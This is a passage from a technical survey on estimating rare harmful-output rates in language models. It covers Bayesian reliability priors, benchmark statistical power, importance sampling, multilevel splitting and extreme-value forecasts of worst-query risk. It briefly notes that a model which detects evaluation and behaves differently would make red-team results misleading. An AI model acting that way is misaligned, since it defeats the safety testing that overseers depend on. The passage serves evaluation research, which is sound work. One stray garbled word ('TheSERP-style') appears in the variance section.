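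The guarantee weakens when the model will answer far more queries than it was tested on. If a developer has 30,000 clean outputs and the model is about to answer a billion queries, the worst-case probability of no harmful output falls back to about 0.5, its value before testing. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn against choosing a prior because it looks pessimistic. If the assessor assumes that faulty software fails often, a short clean run seems to prove that the software isn't faulty. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim and particular data.

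In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) asked how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than the human rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile. The classical method requires 275 million miles. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

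These figures come from a two-point calculation like the one above. The least favourable prior puts the optimistic weight at the engineering goal, g = 1.09 × 10^−10, and the rest just above the human rate, h. Each clean mile multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 1 + h − g, so raising them from 9:1 to 19:1 takes ln(19/9)/(h − g) miles, or about 69 million. The calculation assumes that every mile has the same chance of a fatality, that miles are independent, and that the car doesn't change during testing. The optimistic weight is on rates at or below the goal, with none assigned to zero itself, so no number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the goal.

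The independence assumption is especially doubtful in tests of language models, because outputs cluster by query and by template. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence. Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite related work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. Poor records can also mislead an assessor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad study logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Even an assessor who uses such logs conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

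### How far one clean benchmark can shift belief

Kaur applies the same reasoning to published safety benchmarks, without choosing a prior. The central quantity is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another. Kaur compares a harm rate p with a lower rate rp, where r is usually one half. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

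[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n, or about e^(−np(1 − r)).

If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are multiplied by 0.77. An evaluator who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 0.44. When the lower rate is half the higher one, cutting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

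Kaur then assumes an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. Within that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 × 10^−5. Comparing p with zero (r = 0) only halves this boundary. The limit is an assumption about cost, and Angell and colleagues labelled far more outputs, though for only 313 requests.

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. For 520 prompts, this happens when the higher rate is above 0.133%. Above about 0.27%, even a single failure in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would be expected to produce more. At 1%, both results therefore favour the lower rate, the clean one more strongly. This doesn't apply when the lower rate is exactly zero, because a single correctly labelled failure refutes that hypothesis.

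Kaur's audit applies these formulas to eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items. If the true harm rate were 1%, seven of the eight would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. If it were 0.1%, StrongREJECT would come out clean 73% of the time, AdvBench 59%, and even the largest suite 12%. The suites are worse at comparing two models. Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and the eight suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect it.

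The audit ran no models and assumed its harm rates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. So the audit shows only what tests of these sizes could detect under ideal conditions. They would detect less if the prompts were clustered.

Better attacks can provide more evidence than larger benchmarks. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But to know the 90% figure, the evaluator needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the model being tested detects the evaluation and behaves differently, the figure will be too high.

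### Whether engineering evidence can supply the prior

Someone who claims a system is perfect can reply that confidence should come from how the developer built and checked it, as well as from testing. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two such arguments: the same process produced earlier products that turned out to have no faults, or the checks applied to this product are known to catch nearly all faults.

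This reply is right about the logic, but it requires very strong engineering evidence. Suppose a developer has 30,000 clean outputs and wants a 0.95 probability that the harm rate is zero rather than 10^−7. Rearranging the formula shows that the prior probability must already be 0.9499, so the test adds almost nothing.

A record of earlier successes has the same weakness as the test. If ten earlier models each produced 30,000 clean outputs, a rate of 10^−7 would have given that record 97% of the time, so the record is also only weak evidence for zero over 10^−7. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, for conventional software, even a long history of successful verification can't distinguish systems without design faults from systems whose faults cause very low failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid the difficulty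 by moving the probability weight from zero to a small positive rate. That may be good enough for running a reactor, but it means no longer claiming that the rate is zero.

It is also hard to establish whether the checks themselves justify much confidence. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observes that assurance standards for critical software aim at products in which nobody expects to find faults or see failures, so counting faults and failures can't show whether the standards work. Rushby proposes experiments to test the theory behind the standards.

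The argument also fits language models poorly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict it to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and the researchers working on self-driving cars look for prior confidence mainly in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. No one can check a large model's training in that way. The available track record also counts against such confidence, since all five of the safety-trained models that Angell and colleagues sampled heavily produced harmful outputs.

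Engineering evidence can justify assigning some probability to a harm rate of exactly zero when a system's design makes harmful outputs impossible. If a system can only return answers from a fixed list that people have checked, its harm rate is zero unless there is a mistake in the list or the code, and engineers can inspect both. Safety training does not provide this guarantee because it makes harmful outputs less likely but still possible.

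## Estimating rarer rates with importance sampling

Estimating a query risk R by counting harmful outputs takes more samples as R gets smaller. For a standard error of 10% of R, an evaluator needs about 100/R outputs. For a single query, that means a million outputs if the risk is one in 10,000 and a hundred million if it is one in a million. Importance sampling can achieve the same precision with far fewer. The evaluator samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, which produces harmful outputs more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two distributions.

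### The estimator

Let P(x) be the probability that the model being tested, or target model, gives output x to the query. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if not. The query risk is the total probability of the harmful outputs:

R = Σ P(x)·h(x).

Let Q(x) be the probability of x under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

R = Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·h(x),

which is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. The evaluator therefore draws n outputs from the proposal, gives each harmful one the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), counts each harmless one as zero, and averages:

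R̂ = (1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·h(xᵢ).

The weights are easy to compute given both models' token probabilities. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target model can.

Suppose the query risk is 0.0001 and the proposal makes every harmful output 5,000 times as likely, so half of its outputs are harmful. Each harmful output then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. If 260 of 500 outputs are harmful, the estimate is 260 × 0.0002/500, or 0.000104. The standard error is about 4.5% of the true risk. Ordinary sampling would need five million outputs to match that standard error.

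The variance of the estimate is

Var(R̂) = (1/n)·[Σ P(x)²·h(x)/Q(x) − R²].

TheSERP-style variance of the estimate would be zero if the evaluator could sample from Q(x) = P(x)·h(x)/R, which is the target model's own distribution restricted to harmful outputs. Every output would be harmful and have a weight of exactly R. Constructing this ideal proposal requires already knowing R, so nobody can use it, but a good proposal should resemble it.

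Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

Var(R̂) = (R²/n)·[(1 − s)/s + D/s].

Here s is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful. D, the chi-square divergence, measures how far the mix of harmful outputs under the proposal differs from the mix under the target model. It is zero when the proposal makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor. A proposal can therefore produce plenty of harmful outputs and still give a poor estimate if their mix is very different from the target model's.

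### How many outputs a proposal needs

The number of outputs required grows exponentially with the mismatch between the two distributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure this mismatch by L, the average of ln[P(x)/(R·Q(x))] over the harmful outputs that the target model would produce. L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the proposal from the ideal proposal. If the logarithm doesn't vary too much across these outputs, about e^L outputs are necessary and sufficient for the estimate of R to have a small relative error.

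Two simple cases are consistent with this. If the evaluator samples from the target model itself, L is ln(1/R) and the required number of outputs is about 1/R. With the ideal proposal, L is zero and one output is enough.

For language models, L adds up over the tokens of an answer. If each token contributes 0.05, an answer of 100 tokens has L = 5, and the estimate needs about 150 outputs. It needs about 22,000 at 200 tokens and about 485 million at 400. Ordinary sampling would need fewer than 485 million for any risk above two in a billion. Small differences between the proposal and the target model can therefore ruin the estimate for long answers.

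Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show when the estimate for a rare event converges to the true risk in relative terms. It does so if and only if the weight becomes negligible compared with nR for nearly all harmful outputs that the target model itself would produce. This means that no typical harmful output of the target model should be able to shift the estimate noticeably on its own. The paper also notes that n must be much larger than 1/s, or the sample may well contain no harmful outputs and give an estimate of zero.

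Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if the sample size n is far below e^L, the estimate will almost always be too low.

### Measuring harmful outputs directly

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five safety-trained models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. For each target model, the proposal was a version of that model shifted toward harmful outputs. They used 10% of the requests to choose how strongly to shift it, then used the same proposal for every request.

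They compared the results with counts from 10,000 ordinary outputs per request. Importance sampling matched those counts with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and they report estimating risks near 10^−4 from 500 outputs. At that risk, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain a harmful output only about 5% of the time. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in answer to innocuous questions. Importance sampling did at least as well as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behaviour.

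The agreement is good evidence for risks of about 10^−4 and above, but not for much smaller ones. Angell and colleagues left out every request that produced no harmful output in 10,000 tries, which excluded most of the requests with the lowest risks. Counting also overestimates the risk of some requests that remain. A request with a risk of 10^−5 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful output in 10,000 tries, and if it does, counting gives a risk of 10^−4 or more, which is at least ten times too high.

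The method also requires white-box access, because the evaluator needs the model's weights to build the shifted version. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need less access, but for now an outside evaluator can't use the method on a model available only through a company's interface. Importance sampling also reduces only the noise in each query's estimated risk, not the variance from testing only some queries, which is V/m in the earlier formula.

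That variance could be large, because even ordinary rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated risk was 5 × 10^−12 in the original wording and 1.5 × 10^−3 in the riskiest paraphrase. If users chose among the 26 wordings at random, that paraphrase alone would raise the average risk to about 6 × 10^−5, more than ten million times the figure for the original.

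Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so Angell and colleagues checked it with ordinary sampling. They took 100 requests and drew 100 outputs for each wording.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, original wording | Same requests, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is clearly real, although this check can't confirm figures like 5 × 10^−12. If a study of mitigation compute tests only one wording of each request, it could find that the risk is almost gone when a paraphrase still regularly gets harmful answers.

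### Sampling over inputs

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models that always choose the most likely next token, so only the input was random. They estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. To do this with importance sampling, they searched for inputs that favour the token and then reweighted them. Limited to 65,536 model calls, they estimated probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and compared the results with counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

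These methods beat the alternatives that Wu and Hilton tried, but they often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no input that produced them. The models had one to four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each event was the output of a single token. The results were useful early evidence that evaluators could estimate such small probabilities, but these tests were much simpler than measuring harmful answers to realistic requests.

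### Multilevel splitting

Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. It requires a score that shows how close a case is to the rare event. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising thresholds for the score, and passing the last one means that the event has happened, then

P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

The evaluator estimates each factor in turn:

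1. Draw 1,000 cases from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the first threshold so that the top 100 cases pass. The first factor is then 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change the copies through many small random moves, rejecting any move that takes a case below the threshold. The rules for the moves must ensure that the cases end up distributed like random cases from above the threshold.
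5. Set a higher threshold and repeat until the next threshold would lie beyond the event itself. Then count the share of cases in which the event has happened, and multiply all the factors.

If the event has happened in 250 of the 1,000 cases after the evaluator passes six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.25, or 2.5 × 10^−7. Ordinary sampling would need four million cases on average to find one example.

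In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations, using Wu and Hilton's tokens and small models. Activations are lists of numbers, so they are easier to change gradually than text. The score is the chosen token's margin over the most likely other token. For probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, this method avoided most of the zero estimates that searching over inputs produced.

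But the method samples from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real activations. Some estimates were much too low where the fitted distribution had the wrong tails, and running the random moves for longer was unlikely to help. Some of the sampled activations also may not correspond to any possible text. Another method, which tends to overestimate, did worse than this one when Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions equally, but better when they penalised underestimates more heavily, as a safety evaluator might.

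Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to find prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open models and, for long answers only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They estimated probabilities under an artificial distribution of prompts, built by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and warn against reading these probabilities as rates in actual use.

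Answer length makes a convenient score because it rises gradually. Harm is harder to score. If a judge gives every refusal a zero, the evaluator can't tell which refusals are closer to a harmful answer, and so has no basis for choosing which ones to split.

### Markov chains and learned proposals

Dorman and colleagues also need a graded score, but they keep the prompt fixed and sample whole outputs. Their Markov chain starts with one completion, keeps its beginning up to a random point, and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours extreme scores. They vary how strongly the rule favours extreme scores, then combine the samples and reweight them to recover the model's original distribution. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights if the score depends only on the text.

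Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. To check whether the chains had run long enough, they doubled the chains' length. This changed some tail estimates by almost as much as the estimates themselves, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

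A chain that makes local edits can also miss harmful outputs that differ greatly from its current text. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities below about 10^−5, and it found none.

Their own method trains the proposal by adjusting a copy of the model's weights. They tested it on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10^−9, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For one family of events, defined by the presence of particular tokens, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below 10^−7, even counting the work of training the proposal. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. At that precision, distinguishing a slowly falling rate from a flat one would take many repetitions.

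Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently. The other checks described here at probabilities below 10^−5 also used tokens or readability scores. For answers that a judge would label harmful, the comparison by Angell and colleagues goes down only to about 10^−4.

### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

For the earlier query with a risk of 0.0001, the target model might produce two kinds of harmful output, A and B, each with probability 0.00005. For example, A could be a direct answer and B a story that contains the answer. The table shows three proposals that each produce harmful outputs half the time.

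| Proposal's share of A and B | Weights of A and B | True standard error with 500 outputs, as a share of R | Chance of seeing no B in 500 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 0.0002 and 0.0002 | 4.5% | practically 0 |
| 49.9% and 0.1% | 0.0001 and 0.05 | 71% | 61% |
| 50% and 0.0001% | 0.0001 and 50 | 2,236% | 99.95% |

With the third proposal, the evaluator will almost certainly see only kind A. About 250 outputs will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001, which gives an estimate near 0.00005. The standard error calculated from these outputs is 4.5% of the estimate, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.000046 to 0.000054. This interval looks precise, but the true risk is nearly twice its upper end.

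The estimator is still unbiased. In about one run in 2,000, an output of kind B appears and adds 50/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 10%, a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates balance the underestimates in all the other runs. An evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate. If the proposal can't produce kind B at all, every estimate will be too low.

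This matters especially when someone plots risk against mitigation compute. Suppose the rate of kind A follows the power law 0.001·C^−0.5, while the mitigation doesn't affect kind B, whose rate stays at 0.00001. If the proposal misses kind B at every budget, the evaluator will usually get these results, apart from sampling noise.

| Mitigation compute C | True risk | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
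| 1 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.00011 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000011 | 0.000001 |

The estimates follow a perfect power law, but the true risk has a floor at one in 100,000. Drawing more outputs from the same proposal would only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong conclusion.

An estimate can also fall when the risk hasn't changed. The target model differs at every budget, so the evaluator needs a new proposal each time. In the example with equal risks, the estimate halves if the proposal covers both kinds of harm at one budget but only kind A at the next. A falling curve may therefore mean the model is getting safer, the proposals are getting worse, or both.

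Adversarial training gives a particular reason to expect this. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling has to find examples of the rare behaviour, and that training a model to lower the resulting estimate is essentially adversarial training. If a developer uses similar searches to train the model and to build the proposal, training removes the harmful outputs that the search can find, and those that remain will tend to be ones the proposal also misses.

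### Which checks can catch it

The most common check is the effective sample size. For the harmful outputs in a sample, it is

(Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of harmful outputs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains how it relates to the chi-square divergence, which is D in the variance formula when the calculation covers only harmful outputs. A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't show that the proposal covers every kind of harm. With the third proposal above, the 250 harmful outputs have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 250, the maximum possible. The true value of D is about 125,000, but nearly all of it comes from outputs that the evaluator hasn't seen.

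Yang and colleagues warn about this with a toy example in which most samples missed the poorly covered region and so severely underestimated the divergence. They use the effective sample size to guide training, but say that the observed weights don't guarantee coverage of unobserved harmful outputs.

The estimated standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it will probably fall within any chosen tolerance by some sample size that doesn't depend on how bad the proposal is. They suggest instead checking that the largest single weight is below some share of the total, perhaps 1%. This check works better in their examples, but it fails in a case they construct, where a single point that the proposal rarely produces holds about half the target probability. In the example here, the third proposal passes this check too, because the largest weight is 0.4% of the total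 among harmful outputs.

Using several proposals is more informative, provided they differ in how they make harmful outputs more likely. If one gives 0.0001 and another gives 0.00005 with narrow error bars on both, at least one is wrong, and a missed kind of harm is the likely explanation for the lower figure. The evaluator can also pool them. When a share αₖ of the outputs comes from proposal Qₖ, the weight becomes

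w(x) = P(x)/[α₁Q₁(x) + α₂Q₂(x) + …],

so a kind of harm needs good coverage from only one of the proposals. But if they all have the same blind spot, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Repeating the test with one proposal is even less use, because each run will probably miss the same outputs.

The target model can be one of the pooled proposals. If it supplies a share α of the outputs, no weight can exceed 1/α, which rules out weights like the 50 in the table. But with α = 0.5 and 500 outputs, the evaluator still has only about a 1% chance of seeing kind B, the missed kind.

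Ordinary sampling is the best check where it is feasible, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what harmful outputs look like. It can still miss kinds that are rare enough. In the example, a sample of 10,000 ordinary outputs would include kind B only 39% of the time, and the check gets weaker as mitigation lowers the risks.

An evaluator can also test the proposal directly with ordinary harmful outputs, which are those the target model itself produces. The condition from Beh and colleagues concerns the weights of these outputs, so the evaluator can collect some, compute their weights and compare them with nR̂. For the third proposal, nR̂ is about 0.025, while an output of kind B has a weight of 50, so a single example would expose the problem. Half of the target model's harmful outputs are of kind B, so a sample of five would include at least one about 97% of the time. Collecting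 five takes about 50,000 ordinary outputs at this risk, far fewer than the five million needed to match the precision of a good proposal.

A developer could do this at smaller compute budgets, where harmful outputs are more common, and then check whether later proposals still cover every kind of harmful output found there. Mitigation might still leave or create a kind too rare to appear in the earlier samples.

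Importance sampling can't remove the limit on what a test can guarantee without assumptions about coverage. Every proposal leaves some outputs no more likely than they are under the target model, and a missed kind of harm could be among them. Ruling out that harm by sampling would take at least as many outputs as the rule of three requires. For example, an evaluator might have an importance sampling estimate of one in a million and 30,000 ordinary outputs for the same query, none of them harmful. Without assumptions about the proposal, the 95% upper bound is still one in 10,000.

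## Extrapolating to the most dangerous queries with extreme value theory

Importance sampling can estimate even a very low risk for a query that an evaluator already has. But a deployed model gets far more queries than anyone tests, and some of them will probably be riskier than every query in the test set. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the highest values in a sample to the higher ones that a larger sample would contain.

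### The largest of many draws

The average of many independent draws tends toward a normal distribution, almost regardless of the distribution they come from. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest draw. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a stable form as the number of draws grows, that form must be a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

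A maximum uses only one value from each sample, so statisticians often use every value above some high threshold u instead. The amounts by which these values exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In the notation of Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, the share of them larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the tail, and the shape ξ determines whether it ends. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which falls quickly but never reaches zero. If ξ is positive, the tail falls more slowly, as a power of y.

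| Shape ξ (with σ = 1) | Upper limit | Share of excesses larger than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 above the threshold | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | None | 2.8% |

Query risk is a probability, so it can never be higher than one. An evaluator would like to know whether there is a smaller maximum, such as 1%, that no query's risk exceeds.

### From ten queries to a forecast

Jones and colleagues start by estimating the query risk q of each of m evaluation queries. They convert each risk to a score,

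ψ = −log(−log q),

using natural logarithms. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a risk of 1% has −1.53, and a risk of 99% has 4.60. The score grows without limit as q approaches one, so any upper limit on the score corresponds to a limit on the risk below one.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, which corresponds to ξ = 0. Then log S is approximately a straight line for high scores:

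log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores. Each score needs an estimate of how rare it is, and the paper doesn't specify which one they used. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a figure that it was i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest of m scores.

The forecast for n queries is the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives

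−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with log n − b, but the line before it implies log n + b, which is what Schwarzer and Niekum give. Converting Q back to a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q)), the forecast of the worst-query risk, which is the highest risk among n queries.

Suppose the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has a risk above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10^−5. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, and under this method each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 5/6 again.

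| Number of queries n | Size of the exponent | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 0.00034 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.67 | 0.021 |

For 100,000 queries, the formula as printed gives a risk of 0.98, so the sign matters to anyone implementing the method from the paper.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three distributions applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, and it falls as a power law with more training. Searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect the negative logarithm of the highest query risk to fall as a power law in n. This analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel, but it doesn't rule out the other two distributions.

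### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a piece of information about it. Jones and colleagues dropped any query that already contained the answer. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base models. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log q.

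| | Straight line through the top ten scores | Log-normal rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 with an evaluation set of 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

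Schwarzer and Niekum show that the fitting procedure itself tends to push forecasts up. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, fitting ten scores and extrapolating to a hundred times as many queries gives, on average, the worst score expected among 4.6 times as many queries as intended. A developer would rather overestimate the worst-query risk than underestimate it, so the 34% looks like an advantage, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating the upward bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores fitted, the distance extrapolated and the shape of the tail.

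To save compute, Jones and colleagues measured risk in the main test as the probability of one specific sentence containing the information, which ignores every other way of giving the same answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 outputs per query and counted those that contained a key word from the answer. From an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among up to 10,000 queries, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Reusing the highest risk in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47, so this task was easier than the main test, but their method still did much better. When the highest risk was below 0.5 in the evaluation set and above 0.5 in the larger set, the method predicted a value above 0.5 three times out of four.

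Results on real user prompts were less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and defined the risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, fitting the line to the top ten of 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the worst size, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model.

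Forty-four prompts is a small evaluation set, but Schwarzer and Niekum also identify two causes of error unrelated to sampling noise. The tail may curve away from a straight line beyond the tested scores, or deployment may include a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. The second cause may be less common in the main test by Jones and colleagues, where one model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, than in real traffic, which is much more varied.

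Angell and colleagues ran a forecasting test with direct estimates of query risk, using their importance sampling method. They took the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment and used a random 30% of them to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

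They took F directly from the 30%, without fitting a tail, and their predictions were close to the true probabilities at a range of thresholds.

This is useful evidence that importance sampling estimates are good enough for the purpose, but the prediction task was fairly easy. The second set was only 2.3 times the size of the first, and a random split almost certainly puts some rewordings of every request in both sets. The test therefore covers only new wordings of familiar requests.

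### Looking for an upper limit below one

Neither method can detect an upper limit on query risk. When Angell and colleagues take F from the evaluation set, F(τ) equals one for any τ at or above the highest risk observed, so the predicted chance of anything worse is zero, however large n is. The straight-line method assumes no limit below one. Its forecast score grows in proportion to log n, so the forecast risk approaches one as n grows. In the example above, the forecast risk reaches 2% at a billion queries and 11% at a trillion. Even if no query had a risk above 0.1%, the forecast would pass 0.1% before a million queries and keep rising.

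Schwarzer and Niekum may have seen something like this in practice. On a broader set of WildChat prompts, they fitted lines to several scores, including response length and toxicity. For three scores, the forecasts were too high by more than noise and local curvature could explain. This would happen if each score had an upper limit beyond the range used to fit the line, but they couldn't confirm this explanation with further checks.

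An evaluator can instead estimate ξ by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores. A negative estimate would suggest an upper limit, but a precise estimate requires many extreme values. With k values above the threshold, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k if ξ is above −0.5. If the true ξ is −0.1, a 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.46 with ten values, and from −0.28 to 0.08 with a hundred.

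Small differences in ξ lead to very different limits. In the earlier example, the threshold is a risk of 10^−6, which one query in 100 exceeds, and the fitted line corresponds to σ = 0.079. Keeping σ fixed and changing ξ gives these limits.

| Shape ξ | Implied upper limit on query risk |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.00009 |
| −0.1 | 0.0019 |
| −0.05 | 0.059 |
| −0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0 | None below 1 |

An evaluator with 10,000 queries would have about a hundred values above this threshold, and the interval for the shape, from −0.28 to 0.08, includes every row of the table. The rows are also hard to tell apart from the data. The risk level exceeded by one query in 10,000 would be 0.000033 with a shape of −0.1 and 0.000068 with a shape of zero, so the two differ by only a factor of two at the edge of the sample.

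Zhou uses toxicity scores for the outputs of four open models to show how easily such estimates can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 extreme values per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test on the pilot data had not detected a problem.

Zhou also found a false upper limit. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimated shape ξ was −1.01, because the toxicity classifier's scores can't exceed 1 and many of them were just below it. Converting the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling, changed the estimate to −0.18. The score −log(−log q) also removes the ceiling at 1, but any other cap on the measured risks could cause the same problem. Estimates can also change with the threshold. When Zhou compared pairs of models at five thresholds, one pair appeared to differ at only one of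 them. An evaluator should therefore report ξ over a range of thresholds and not trust a limit that appears at only one.

Even a well-estimated upper limit would describe only the riskiest possible query at one mitigation budget, while a floor is a limit on the average risk. In the running example, the worst of a billion queries has a forecast risk of 2%, but the average risk is at most about one in a million. This is because 99% of queries have a risk below one in a million, and the riskiest 1% add only about 6 × 10^−8 to the average.

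### Repeating the fit at several budgets

Because these forecasts hold the model fixed, a developer who wants to learn about a floor would have to repeat the fit at several mitigation budgets and see what happens to the dangerous tail. Let s(τ, C) be the share of queries that still have a risk above τ after mitigation compute C. The harm rate then satisfies

τ·s(τ, C) ≤ p(C) ≤ τ + s(τ, C).

The lower bound counts only the queries with a risk above τ. The upper bound gives each of those queries a risk of one and every other query a risk of τ.

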